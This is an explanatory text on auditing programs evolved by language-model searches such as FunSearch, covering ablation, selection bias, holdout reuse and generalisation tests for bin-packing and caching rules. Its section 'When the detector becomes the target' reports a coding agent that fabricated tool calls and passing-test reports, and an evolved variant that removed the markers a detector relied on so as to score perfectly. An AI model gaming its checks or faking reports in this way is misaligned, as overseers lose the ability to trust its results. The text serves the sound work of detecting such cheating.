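FunSearch's designers count readable programs among the advantages of their method. Herrmann and Pallez tested this with a stricter standard, under which a method is interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results. One of their examples is a ten-line packing rule from *Evolution of Heuristics*, for bins of capacity 100. For an item of size `s`, a bin with free space `b`, and a remaining gap `d = b − s`, it calculates

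`score = b / ((e^d + 0.7) × e^d) + s√d / b + 0.3`

and adds another 0.5 if `d` is more than three times `s`. Each operation is simple, but the behaviour becomes clear only after some calculation. For an item of size 40, the scores are:

| Gap left in the bin | 0 | 1 | 3 | 20 | 40 | 60 (an empty bin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 23.8 | 5.7 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.4 |

The first term is large only for a nearly perfect fit, and the second is largest when the gap equals the item's size. For whole-number sizes, the rule therefore accepts a gap of 0, 1, or at least 27, and opens a new bin rather than leave a gap of 2 to 26. It works in much the same way as c12, but neither 2 nor 26 appears in the code. Herrmann and Pallez conclude that nobody could have predicted from the code that the rule would beat Best-Fit.

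Checking the rule for cheating is easier than explaining why it performs well. Its ten lines only return scores, and fixed code packs the items, so a reader can rule out a lost item.

Longer programs are hard to check by reading alone. *AICHILLES* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined an evolved program for Prism, the task of assigning language models to GPUs. The original program has 45 lines and places each model in a single pass. The evolved program has 456 lines and tries several orders and placement rules, then repeatedly moves and swaps models to improve each result. After reading it, Zhou and colleagues suspected that it would be slow on large clusters and that it overfit the benchmark, but they had to run both programs on new workloads to confirm this.

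Reading the leading programs works best when the reader knows what to look for. *Vulcan* (2025) describes a search for rules that decide which objects to remove from a cache. Each rule had to report how much memory it used for its own records. Manual inspection showed that all fifty evolved rules under-reported this figure, so they exceeded their memory budget. The evaluator had missed the fault and measured a 3% to 5.1% improvement over removing the oldest object first.

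### Removing parts one at a time

In an ablation, the auditor removes one part of a program, runs the rest, and restores the part before removing the next. This works even when the code is too long or obscure to understand by reading. A strange line that accounts for most of the score is a good place to look for cheating. For example, removing the line that discards items from the packing program would raise its count from two bins to three on the six-item list. The auditor can also delete parts that contribute nothing, which leaves less to read. In c12, deleting five of the eleven branches changes no placement, because they only order bins that always rank below an empty one.

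Poudel and colleagues applied this method to FRC, their cache-eviction policy. FRC scores each token by a weighted sum of three signals: the attention it receives from recent tokens, the attention its neighbours receive, and the strongest attention it receives from any single part of the model. At 83% compression, the full policy scored 91.23. Removing the neighbour signal and rescaling the other weights lowered the score by 3.20 points, while removing the strongest-attention signal lowered it by only 0.22. In a separate test, selecting single tokens instead of blocks changed the score by about 0.1. Most of FRC's advantage therefore comes from how it scores tokens, and a user could drop the strongest-attention signal with little loss in score.

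Evolved parts can also be tested by adding them to the baseline one at a time, as in *Large Language Model-Driven Full-Component Evolution of Adaptive Large Neighborhood Search* (2026). The method it studies improves a solution, such as a delivery route, by repeatedly destroying part of it and repairing it. A language model evolved seven components of this method. In tests on finding a short round trip through many cities, the new destruction step alone reduced the gap to the reference solution by 73.6%, and the new repair step alone reduced it by 9.5%.

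The seven separate reductions add up to more than 250%, so the components must partly do the same job. This overlap can make ablation misleading, because when two parts duplicate each other, each looks useless if removed alone. Removing them together reveals their joint contribution. Repeated runs are also needed to confirm small differences. According to the paper, under a time limit even a component with the same logic as the original could score differently, because the researchers ran the tests in separate batches.

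Sometimes an earlier program is a better place to start the audit. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) found that about 30% of the lines added during a search were identical to lines it had previously deleted. On mathematical tasks, tuning the constants of one intermediate program often matched or exceeded the final score. If a shorter ancestor scores as well as the final program after tuning, the code added later is unnecessary and does not need to be audited.

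### When the detector becomes the target

All these methods are less reliable when the search can gain by defeating them. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of its variants. In one experiment, the goal was to stop the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from claiming to have used tools when it had not. For example, instead of running a program's tests, the model sometimes wrote out a command and a made-up report that every test had passed.

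The agent's code added special markers to its records whenever it really used a tool. When the model invented a tool call, it tended to imitate those records, markers included, so the detector checked for markers in the model's own text. A variant earned up to 1 point for avoiding invented tool calls, and up to 2 if it also used tools in every call to the model.

Over 150 iterations, the best variant that did not cheat scored 1.67. Another variant reached the perfect score of 2 after only two modifications by replacing the markers with a different record format, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The model could still invent tool use, but it had no markers to copy, so the detector found nothing. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agent, and they report that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the agent could see it.

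A detector's verdict should stay out of the objective. If the verdict affects the score, a program can score higher by cheating less or by hiding its cheating better, and hiding may take fewer changes. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) takes this risk in training a model to do machine-learning tasks. A judge reads each submission before it runs, and flagged code receives a reward of −0.5, so code that cheats but isn't flagged avoids the penalty.

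Vesper keeps the reviewer's verdict out of the score, but barring flagged programs still favours exploits that the reviewer cannot recognise. Treating each confirmed flag as a fault in the evaluator is safer. The designer can then pause the search, add an output check for the missing requirement and rescore the stored candidates. The reviewer's comments should also stay out of the prompts, because they would show the model what to hide. At least one reviewer should see only the finalists, so that the search cannot adapt to that reviewer's verdicts.

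## Choosing instances and correcting for luck in selection

The winner's score will be too high even if the evaluator has no flaws and every candidate does the task as intended. The search scores candidates on a limited number of instances, and each candidate happens to suit some instances better than others. Any single candidate's score is right on average, but the search returns the candidate with the highest score, which is likely to have been lucky in its instances.

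### How large the illusion is

An evaluator might score 1,000 equally good candidates by averaging each one's results over 5 instances. If a candidate's score on one instance varies around its true average with a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error, or typical error of the 5-instance average, is 1/√5 ≈ 0.447 points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest of the 1,000 errors is on average about 3.24 standard errors above zero, so the winner looks about 1.45 points better than it is. With 500 instances, the standard error falls to 0.0447 points and the overestimate to about 0.145 points.

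| Equally good candidates | 5 instances | 50 instances | 500 instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 | 0.46 | 0.145 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.17 | 0.69 | 0.22 |

Going from a thousand candidates to a million increases the amount by which luck inflates the best candidate's score by only half, whereas using a hundred times as many instances cuts it to a tenth. A designer concerned about luck should therefore add instances before shortening the search.

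Real candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapt a formula from animal breeding to estimate that part. If true quality varies between candidates with standard deviation `s`, and `e` is the standard error of a score, then on average

`true lead = measured lead × s² / (s² + e²)`

where both leads are over the average candidate. If `s` is also 0.447 in the example with 5 instances, half of the winner's lead is real. With 500 instances, 99% of it is.

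The value of `e` should include only errors that differ between candidates. For example, a hard list of items lowers every packing program's score without changing which one wins. Closely related programs also tend to be lucky on the same instances, so 1,000 rewrites of one parent provide fewer independent chances of a lucky score than 1,000 unrelated programs.

### Evidence from real searches

Hu and Tang measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own prompts, where the selection step is the same as in program search. In each of 20 generations, the model wrote four variants of the current prompt, and the best variant replaced it if it scored higher on a fixed set of items. They also measured accuracy on 600 items not used for selection. The final score was 13 to 20 percentage points too high with 16 selection items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. On one task, sorting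 customers' banking queries, the 16-item score rose by 12.5 points while accuracy on the 600 items did not improve.

Luck can also lead the search to a worse result. On a task of classifying questions by type, the smaller of two models gained 24.2 points of real accuracy with 256 selection items, but only 13.7 points with 16 items. On school mathematics problems, however, the number of items made no clear difference.

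More instances per candidate also mean fewer candidates for the same computing budget. Hu and Tang ran GEPA, an evolutionary search for prompts, with 16 and with 256 items. After 2,250 evaluations, it had collected 91 candidates with 16 items and 9 with 256. The real gains were about the same, so a small selection set can be enough to find a good program. But the reported gains were very different, so a small set is not enough to measure how good the program is. In a shorter run on the banking queries, GEPA with 16 items reported an improvement of 18.8 points when the real one was 1.2.

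Evaluation noise can make a search pointless. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, studied searches for agent scaffolds, the code that organises a language model's calls. Typical evaluations were so noisy that every automated method they tried chose a scaffold worse than a majority vote over the model's answers.

### A bound for candidates fixed in advance

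The calculations so far assume normally distributed errors. A more general guarantee needs only independent instances and scores between 0 and 1. For one candidate chosen before anyone draws the instances, Hoeffding's inequality says that its average over `m` instances differs from its true average by more than ε with probability at most 2exp(−2ε²`m`). For `N` such candidates, the probability that at least one is off by that much is at most `N` times as large. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, state the result in this form. Setting the probability to δ and solving for ε gives

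`gap ≤ √( ln(2N/δ) / (2m) )`

This holds for all `N` candidates at once with probability at least 1 − δ, so it holds for the winner too.

For a million candidates and 20 instances, roughly FunSearch's figures for the packing rule c12, the bound at δ = 0.05 is 0.66, which is almost useless on a scale from 0 to 1. Reducing it to 0.01 takes about 87,500 instances, less than five times the roughly 18,400 needed for a single candidate.

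The bound is pessimistic because it allows for scores anywhere between 0 and 1. If every score is certain to lie between 0.9 and 1, the gap of 0.66 becomes 0.066. The bound also counts each list as one instance, however many items it contains. The five lists of 5,000 items in *Evolution of Heuristics* therefore count as five instances, and for 2,000 candidates the bound exceeds 1. Scores on such long lists vary little, so the real gap was probably much smaller. The guarantee covers only new instances from the same source.

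### Why an adaptive search can do worse

In an evolutionary search, scores on the selection instances decide which programs appear in the next prompt. Later candidates therefore depend on those instances instead of being fixed in advance, so the bound no longer applies with `N` as the number of candidates tried.

Blum and Hardt show how much this can matter by describing an attack on a machine-learning competition. Suppose the competition has 4,000 hidden yes-or-no answers and reports the score of every entry. If a contestant submits 400 random answer sheets, the best will score about 52.3% by luck alone. But the contestant can also combine the sheets that scored at least 50% by taking a majority vote on each question. The combined sheet will score about 57%, though it would still get only 50% on new questions. With `k` submissions and `n` answers, the false gain from this attack grows in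 proportion to √(`k`/`n`), whereas for entries fixed in advance it grows only in proportion to √((log `k`)/`n`).

The same thing can happen without an attacker. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 10,000 random attributes for each data point and labelled the points by coin toss. They picked attributes that correlated with the label in both a training set and a separate holdout set of 10,000 points, then combined 500 of them into one classifier. It scored over 63% on the holdout set, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. If 10,000 classifiers had been fixed in advance, the bound would have limited the error in their holdout scores to about 2.5 percentage points.

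An evolutionary search resembles this procedure when it combines parts of several programs that did well on the same instances. Each part may have been slightly lucky, and the luck adds up.

### Counting programs or counting feedback

One way to restore the guarantee is to count every program that the search could have returned. There are about 2^`b` programs of `b` bits, and that set is fixed in advance, whatever route the search takes through it. Replacing `N` with 2^`b` gives

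`gap ≤ √( (b ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2m) )`

A function of 100 characters at 8 bits each has 800 bits, and guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 for it takes about 28,000 instances. A function ten times as long needs nearly ten times as many. Shorter programs get tighter guarantees from the same number of instances, which is one argument for penalising length during the search.

Long programs may do better in practice than this bound suggests. In *Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2026), the methods evolved with the model Claude generalised better than others, even though they used many input features, which classical theory associates with overfitting. The paper conjectures that the language model's prior knowledge, together with selection among discrete programs, limits overfitting. This is plausible because a model tends to write code that people would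 consider sensible, but the conjecture doesn't provide a number to use in the formula.

Dwork and colleagues instead count the possible sequences of feedback from the evaluator. If the search's random choices are fixed, each new candidate depends only on earlier feedback, so the search can return at most one program per sequence, whatever the program's length. A search that submits 1,000 candidates and receives only a pass or fail for each has 2^1000 possible sequences, and with 1,000 instances the bound is 0.59. If the evaluator stops giving feedback after ten passes, only about 2.7 × 10²³ sequences remain and the bound falls to 0.17. The bound is of little use when the search receives a full numerical score for every candidate, because far more sequences are possible.

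### Reusing a holdout set safely

Dwork and colleagues turned this idea into a reusable holdout, an algorithm that controls the search's access to a second set of instances. For every candidate, it compares the average score on the selection instances with the average on the holdout set. If they differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04 plus random noise, it returns the selection average, which reveals only that the two are close. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average with a little random noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops returning scores.

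The guarantee requires independent instances from one distribution, scores between 0 and 1, and no other access to the holdout set. Under these conditions the number of candidates can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, but the number that overfit can grow only about quadratically. The constants are large. For 1,000 candidates, ten of which overfit, the simpler of the paper's two formulas requires about 17 million holdout instances to keep every answer within 0.1 of the truth with 95% probability. Dwork and colleagues did not intend these values for direct use. In their experiment with random labels, 10,000 points and much less noise were enough to prevent the false 63%.

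Evolutionary search is difficult for this method because the top-scoring programs are disproportionately lucky, and each one that overfits noticeably counts toward its limit on bad hypotheses. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) criticises this limit and proposes a mechanism that gives only yes-or-no answers.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler. It reports a new score, rounded to a multiple of a set margin, only if the score beats the previous best by that margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. For example, if the score is an error rate, the best so far is 0.30 and the margin is 0.01, the Ladder reports 0.30 for an entry with an error of 0.295 and 0.29 for one with an error of 0.287. The error can improve by this margin at most 100 times, so the reported scores reveal little about the hidden instances.

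The Ladder also assumes independent instances and bounded scores. It lets contestants choose their entries in any way, but guarantees only the accuracy of the best score, not of every score. With a suitable margin, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/`n`^(1/3), more slowly than the usual 1/√`n`. A second version needs no preset margin and requires an improvement of at least one standard error. When Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 entries from a real competition, the ranking barely changed because the contestants had hardly overfitted.

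If several searches use the same hidden instances, each leaks more information about them. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of instances the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds. Parallel runs that use one another's results are much like multiple accounts held by one contestant.

A strict margin also discards small real improvements. Hu and Tang replaced the rule "keep it if it scores better" with a significance test at the 5% level. On question classification, this reduced the final gain by 7.4 points for the smaller model and 12.3 for the larger. None of the stricter rules they tested reliably improved whole runs. The Ladder is therefore better for tracking progress on a separate set, for example to decide when to stop, than for choosing parents.

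### Guarantees for algorithms with adjustable parameters

Data-driven algorithm design keeps an algorithm's structure fixed and tunes its parameters on sample problems. *How much data is sufficient to learn high-performing algorithms?* (2019) proves guarantees that hold for any tuning method, including adaptive search. *Data-driven Algorithm Design* (2020) explains that the number of training instances required depends on the complexity of the algorithm family, and that all instances must come from the same distribution.

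The usual measure of complexity is the pseudo-dimension. It is the largest number of instances for which we can set a score threshold each, such that every possible pattern of scores above and below the thresholds is produced by some member of the family. A packing rule with two adjustable thresholds should have a small pseudo-dimension. Free-form programs have no finite pseudo-dimension, because a program of unlimited length can store a separate packing for every list it has seen.

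The theory is therefore most useful after the search, when the designer can freeze the structure of an evolved program and tune only its constants on fresh instances. Two constants with ten possible values each give only 100 candidates, all fixed in advance. With 1,000 fresh instances, the earlier bound limits the gap to 0.064.

### A practical division of the instances

None of these guarantees is tight enough to replace a direct measurement on new instances. The standard solution is to divide the instances into three sets before the search starts.

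| Set | Purpose | What the search learns |
|---|---|---|
| Selection instances | Choosing parents and survivors | Scores and possibly further details |
| Validation set | Choosing among the finalists | Nothing |
| Held-out test set | Comparing the chosen program with the baseline | Nothing |

Choosing among finalists also lets luck inflate the winner's score, but by much less. With ten equally good finalists, 200 validation lists and a standard deviation of 1 point per list, the winner's validation score is about 0.11 points too high on average. Scoring the winner on the test set removes this bias because the test set plays no part in the choice.

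Closely related instances, such as overlapping recordings from one machine, should go into the same set. Public benchmarks need extra caution because their instances and best solutions may be in the language model's training data. When a generator produces the instances, it is safest to draw the test set after freezing the final program.

**Paired comparison.** The evolved program and the baseline should run on the same test instances, and the analysis should use the difference on each one. Suppose both programs' scores vary by 1 point from list to list, mainly because some lists are harder, while the difference between them varies by only 0.45 points. On 100 lists, the standard error of the average difference is 0.045. If the programs ran on separate lists, it would be 0.14, and a true gain of 0.1 points would disappear in the noise. The paired *t* statistic expresses the result in standard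 errors:

`t = √m × (mean difference) / (standard deviation of the differences)`

A gain of 0.1 points here gives *t* = 2.2, just above the usual significance threshold of about 2. The designer would need about 160 lists to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of this size.

*From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) scored candidates on five instances during its searches and ran the final algorithms on twenty others. It compared their results using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired differences by size and checks whether positive or negative ones dominate, so a single extreme instance cannot decide the result. It also applied Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are many comparisons.

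A single run is weak evidence of what a search will usually find. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three search strategies 40 times each on five tasks, with 200 iterations per run. On Cloudcast, the data-copying task, the EvoX strategy had the worst average result per run but the best result across all 40 runs. A fair comparison therefore requires giving each method the same number of runs and reporting that number.

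The best of many runs always scores at least as well as any one of them, but whether the gain is a real improvement depends on the task. Circle packing has only one instance and an exact score, so EvoX's rise from 2.614 for one run to 2.636 for the best of 40 is real. The transaction-scheduling evaluator draws a random workload each time, so part of such a rise would be luck. Oved and colleagues therefore evaluated each run's best program again on that task.

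The designer should use the test set only once, after deciding what result would justify adopting the program. If a disappointing result leads to another search, the test set has influenced that search, as a late audit would, and can then serve only as a validation set. The program selected by the new search needs a new test set.

Researchers can also use a small set of reserved instances to check progress during a run, provided they don't use the results to select candidates. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and one from late in the search on 64 unused items, which took a tenth as many evaluations as the search. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and reduced its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still as large as many real gains, and Hu and Tang estimate that detecting a gain of a few points would take several hundred items.

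### Fixed random seeds

A seed is the number from which a random generator starts, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. Google Cloud recommends using fixed seeds for evaluation and checking the winners on held-out data after the experiment. Fixed seeds make scores repeatable, which helps with debugging, and they expose every candidate to the same instances and simulated random events.

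When each evaluation uses fresh randomness, noise can mislead the search badly. Cheng and colleagues evolved a method for controlling network traffic in a simulator that started data flows at random times within a 10-millisecond window. GEPA first compares each proposal with its parent on a small sample, and on this task it rejected 89% to 97% of proposals. Cheng and colleagues advise scoring each candidate several times and using the median. Fresh randomness also gives a program that reappears many times with trivial changes many chances at a lucky score, and the store keeps the highest.

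But fixing the seed also fixes the set of instances, and the search can overfit to them. Suppose a packing program breaks ties at random and sets its own seed to 17. Changing 17 to 18 produces a new candidate with different tie-breaks. Out of a thousand such seeds, one will look clearly better than the rest on the selection lists but have no advantage on new lists. Running the program twice to check that it gives the same answer does not reveal this, because the fixed seed makes both answers the same.

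Rotation is a compromise in which the evaluator scores all candidates on the same seeds for a few generations, then switches to new seeds and rescores the survivors before comparing them with newcomers. With the settings of *Evolution of Heuristics*, which keeps 20 programs and tries 100 new ones per generation, changing seeds every five generations would add 20 evaluations to every 500, or 4%. Each survivor's first score on the new seeds is free of the luck that helped it survive. Recording the seeds keeps the whole search repeatable.

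The rescoring is essential because otherwise a program that was lucky on the old seeds keeps its inflated score, and a better newcomer may never overtake it. Hu and Tang describe a similar effect, which they call lock-in, when the selection set stays the same. If the current leader's score is 3 points too high, a candidate that is actually 2 points better will lose unless it is also lucky.

There is little evidence yet that rotating the selection set finds better programs. Hu and Tang tested this in one setting with three runs, drawing a new set in every generation, and the final gain did not increase. The more certain benefit is that the designer can trust the score.

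### How much detail to feed back

Besides scores, many searches show the model where earlier programs did badly. This can guide the next rewrite, but it also reveals more about the selection instances. Cheng and colleagues studied this trade-off on a scheduling problem. Cloud companies sell spare machines, called spot instances, that typically cost 60% to 90% less than regular ones. The company can take a spot machine back at any moment. A policy decides when to use a spot machine, pay for a regular one or wait, so that a job finishes by its deadline at the lowest cost. The evaluator replays traces of when spot machines were available.

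Cheng and colleagues compared three levels of feedback. Minimal feedback gave only the overall cost, and the resulting policy reduced costs by 7.7%. Moderate feedback added the five worst scenarios, and the saving rose to 13.0%. Detailed feedback broke down the results for every trace, and the saving was 10.2%. They conclude that some detail helps but that too much can lead to overfitting.

That explanation fits the theory about limited feedback, but the three figures do not establish it. A long report might instead distract the model from the main problem. The difference of 2.8 percentage points could also easily be due to chance, because in the paper's main experiments on this task, the standard deviation over three runs was between 0.5% and 5% of the cost, depending on the system and the model.

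The search used a sample of 30% of the traces, and the final results are for "the full evaluation set", which seems to include that sample. If so, each policy's score comes partly from the traces used to select it. A policy that saved 16% on those traces and 10% on the others would appear to save 11.8%. This overlap would raise the score of the most overfitted policy the most, so it could hide part of the harm from detailed feedback.

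The paper's support for a related claim is weaker than it first appears. The main text reports that evaluating on a single pattern of spot availability led to worse performance on unseen workloads, and cites an experiment in an appendix. That experiment uses 30% of the data for training and holds out 70% for testing. It compares policies evolved on 3% of the training traces with policies evolved on all of them. The savings curves look much alike, and the evolved policy and the two baselines rank in the same order in both cases. Diverse training traces may still be worthwhile, but this experiment shows little visible benefit from them.

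A clearer test would repeat the search several times at each level of feedback and report savings separately for the traces used in the search and for unseen ones. If detailed feedback causes overfitting, the gap between the two should grow as feedback becomes more detailed.

Designers can avoid much of the trade-off by showing the model examples from a separate pool. In their main study, Hu and Tang showed the model failures from 256 items that never counted towards the selection score. For spot machines, designers could show the model the five worst traces from one set and select policies using a different set. A policy written to fit the displayed traces would then gain no advantage in selection unless it also worked on the second set.

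## Testing on kinds of input the search never saw

A held-out test set from the same source as the selection instances can reveal overfitting, but not failures under distribution shift, such as the space the packing rule c12 wastes on small items. To find these failures, the designer has to deliberately choose test inputs that differ from the selection instances. Sim and colleagues did this for five packing rules that language models had helped evolve.

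### Real gains on familiar lists

The evolved rules do well on the lists they were made for. Their score here is the percentage of excess bins, meaning bins beyond the total size of the items divided by the capacity. FunSearch evolved c12 on uniformly distributed sizes and c14, for bins of capacity 100, on sizes from a Weibull distribution, a bell-like curve that here puts most sizes between 20 and 65. On new lists from the same distributions, Sim and colleagues measured these percentages of excess bins:

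| Test lists | Best-Fit | Evolved rule |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 120 items | 5.81 | 5.30 (c12) |
| Uniform, 1,000 items | 4.94 | 2.47 (c12) |
| Weibull, 1,000 items | 4.63 | 3.66 (c14) |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.14 | 0.69 (c14) |
| Weibull, 10,000 items | 4.00 | 0.37 (c14) |

A Weibull list of 5,000 items needs at least about 2,010 bins. Best-Fit uses roughly 83 more than that, and c14 only 14 more.

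Even when item sizes come from the familiar distribution, c12's advantage over Best-Fit grows with the length of the list and can reverse on short ones. Herrmann and Pallez found that c12 used 2% fewer bins on lists of 500 items but did worse on average on lists of fewer than 90. They suggest that c12 gains by keeping large gaps open for later items. A short list has few later items to fill those gaps.

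### The ranking on twelve other datasets

Sim and colleagues then ran ten rules on 6,064 lists from 12 datasets. Bin capacities ranged from 50 to 1.5 million, and list lengths from 27 to a million items. Five of the rules were hand-written: First-Fit, Best-Fit, Next-Fit (which keeps only one bin open), Worst-Fit (which picks the emptiest open bin) and Almost Worst-Fit (which tries the second emptiest first). The other five were c12, c14, a second FunSearch rule called FS2, and two rules from the *Evolution of Heuristics* project called EoH, which came from evolving English thoughts together with code, and EoC, which came from evolving code alone.

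Besides excess bins, the study measured the share of lists on which a rule did at least as well as every other rule. It also used Falkenauer's fitness, which raises the filled fraction of each bin to a power and averages the results. This rewards packings that concentrate the free space in fewer bins. With a power of 2, one full bin and one half-full bin score 0.625, while two bins that are each three-quarters full score 0.5625. The rankings by Falkenauer's fitness followed the same pattern as those by excess bins.

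| Rule | Lists used to evolve it | Result by excess bins |
|---|---|---|
| Best-Fit | None | First overall, and best or tied on 10 of the 12 datasets |
| c12 | Uniform | Second overall, tied for best on one dataset |
| EoC | Weibull | Fourth overall, best on one dataset and tied on another |
| FS2 | Uniform | Best on one dataset, but weak overall |
| EoH | Weibull | Never best and never worst |
| Next-Fit | None | Ninth overall |
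| c14 | Weibull | Last on every dataset |

Best-Fit averaged 5.85% excess bins and c14 averaged 113.21%, so c14 used more than twice the minimum number of bins. c14 came last even on a dataset with lists of a million items whose sizes followed a Weibull distribution with different parameters. Best-Fit matched or beat every other rule on 92% of the lists in the median dataset, compared with 50% for EoC and 18% for First-Fit.

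The published code suggests how c14 can fail so badly. For an item of size `s` and a bin with free space `b`, it first calculates

`f(b) = (b − 100)² / s + b² / s² + b² / s³`

where 100 is the capacity. It makes this value negative unless the item fits exactly, and then subtracts the score of the previous bin. Suppose every item has size 20. A bin that already holds one item has 80 units free, and `f(80)` is 36.8. For an empty bin, `f(100)` is 26.25. A part-filled bin that follows another like it scores −36.8 + 36.8 = 0, while the first empty bin after them scores −26.25 + 36.8 = 10.55. The rule therefore opens a new bin for each item. A hundred items take about 100 bins, whereas Best-Fit needs 20.

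On its own distribution, c14 also opens many bins early, but it later fills them. As Herrmann and Pallez describe, c14 places an item in a bin whenever it exactly fits the space left there. Exact fits are common with thousands of items of varied whole-number sizes below 100. They become rare when sizes run into the thousands, and they never occur in the example above.

Choosing a rule by its score on the familiar distribution can mean picking one that does worse elsewhere. EoH clearly beat EoC on Weibull lists in the experiment that produced both rules, but EoC was generally better in the tests by Sim and colleagues.

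### Why c12 changes with scale

Sim and colleagues conclude that most of the evolved rules do not generalise, but they name c12 as an exception. Its code suggests that c12 generalises simply because on large bins it turns into First-Fit, an old rule that works tolerably well on almost any input. The following analysis of the published code is not part of their study.

The function c12 compares the gap an item would leave in a bin against ten fixed whole numbers, from 2 to 21. In its original problem, the gap in a part-filled bin ranges from 0 to 110. If these values were equally likely, about one gap in five would be 21 or less, and the thresholds would often affect the choice. One of the 12 datasets, Scholl-Hard, has bins of capacity 100,000. If gaps there were spread evenly between 0 and 30,000, fewer than one in a thousand would be 21 or less. Almost every bin would then score 0.99, and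 because ties go to the earliest bin, c12 would act as First-Fit.

A slightly changed version of the earlier six-item list shows the effect. The items are 80, 90, 58, 70, 100 and 50, and the bins have capacity 150. When the 58 arrives, bin 1 has 70 free and bin 2 has 60. Placing it would leave a gap of 12 in bin 1 or 2 in bin 2. c12 scores these at 0.95 and 4, so it picks bin 2. The 70 then fills bin 1 exactly, and the last two items share bin 3.

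Multiplying every size and the capacity by 1,000 makes the two gaps 12,000 and 2,000, and both score 0.99. The function picks bin 1, the 70,000 item no longer fits in any open bin, and the packing uses one more bin.

| Rule | Bins at the original scale | Bins with everything multiplied by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| First-Fit | 4 | 4 |
| Best-Fit | 3 | 3 |
| c12 | 3 | 4 |

The multiplied problem has exactly the same solutions as the original, so the extra bin is due entirely to the constants in the code.

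c12 closely matches First-Fit, with an occasional small gap. On Scholl-Hard, First-Fit tied for first place with Best-Fit and EoC, and c12 placed below them. That dataset has only ten lists, so one extra bin on one list would be enough to put c12 behind.

Shrinking the bins does more harm than enlarging them. Suppose there are 30 items of size 15 and the bins have capacity 50. Putting a second item in a bin would leave 20 units of space, which scores 0.98, while putting it in an empty bin would leave 35, which scores 0.99. The function therefore gives every item its own bin and uses 30 bins, while Best-Fit packs three items to a bin and uses 10.

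In their workshop slides *Interpretability of LLM-evolved heuristics*, Herrmann and Pallez (2025) replaced the fixed numbers with ones that depend on the size of the smallest item, `x`. Their version accepts gaps up to `x`/3 or larger than `x` + 1, and avoids those in between. For `x` = 20 the limits are 6.7 and 21, almost the same as in c12. For `x` = 15 they are 5 and 16, so the rule can leave a gap of 20 after the second item and 5 after the third, and it uses 10 bins. The designer has to know the size of the smallest item in advance, which is a reasonable assumption only for some workloads.

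### Retuning, and lists that each rule wins

To test whether the problem was only poorly chosen constants, Sim and colleagues retuned the rules' constants with irace, a standard tuning program, giving each rule 5,000 evaluations on five lists from the distribution that had produced it. For EoC, which has only two constants, they tried every combination and found nothing better. Over the whole benchmark, excess bins fell by less than 1% for FS2 and c14, and rose by 1% for EoH and 2.5% for c12. Sim and colleagues suggest that the rules are so specialised that "no amount of tuning can address this".

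The experiment does not support a conclusion that strong. Tuning on familiar lists does not select for constants that work on unfamiliar ones, and the example with 15-unit items shows that different constants can fix c12. A fairer test would retune each rule on some lists of the new kind and score it on other lists of that kind.

The experiment suggests that tuning on few instances is risky. After c12 was retuned on five lists, its excess on uniform lists of 1,000 items rose from 2.47% to 5.16%, worse than Best-Fit's 4.94%. The tuner had probably overfitted to those five lists, which may also have been too short to show the benefit of leaving large gaps.

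Sim and colleagues also looked at where each of the ten rules does best. For each rule, they rearranged items with sizes between 20 and 100 to try to evolve 100 lists on which it used fewer bins than all the others. They succeeded for every rule except Next-Fit. They described each of the 900 lists by ten numerical features and plotted them on a two-dimensional map, a method known as instance space analysis. The lists on which evolved rules did best lay mostly apart from those on which hand-written rules did best. Rules evolved on Weibull lists did best in different regions from rules evolved on uniform lists. The rule c12 did best in the same region as Best-Fit.

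Sim and colleagues then tested each rule on the 800 lists built for other rules. FS2 came within 1% of the best result on 28% of them, c12 on 20% and Best-Fit on 12%. On the 12 independent datasets the ranking reversed, with Best-Fit at 40%, c12 at 30% and FS2 at 27%. The researchers suggest the likely reason is that all the evolved lists share the range of item sizes on which FS2 and c12 evolved. These two rules therefore seem to cope well with new orders of familiar items but less well with new distributions of sizes, a weakness that a test suite varying only the order would have missed.

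### The same problem outside bin packing

Georgiev and colleagues encountered a simple case in a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The problem asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that can be placed on an *n* × *n* grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. An easy construction uses 2*n* − 2 tiles, but the minimum is *n* + 2√*n* − 3, rounded up to a whole number. For *n* = 36, the easy construction uses 70 tiles and the minimum is 45.

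The prompt told AlphaEvolve to find a construction for every *n*, but the evaluator scored programs only on perfect squares. The search found programs that are optimal for all perfect squares, but the one that Georgiev and colleagues examined was only sometimes optimal for other values of *n*. They explain that the construction for perfect squares differs slightly from the one that is best in general, and that the scoring did not reward finding the general one. Only 45 of the whole numbers from 1 to 2,025 are perfect squares, so the evaluator left out about 98% of the cases in that range. Testing a few other values would have exposed the failures.

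Poudel and colleagues evolved the cache-eviction policy FRC on RULER's retrieval tasks. It ranked first among the compression methods they compared in all 12 combinations of two models, two prompt lengths and three compression levels of 75% or more. They then tested it on LongBench-v2, a set of multiple-choice questions about long documents, with one model at 83% compression. FRC kept 65.0% of the uncompressed model's score, while ExpectedAttention, a competing method that ranks tokens by the size of their stored keys, kept 91.7%.

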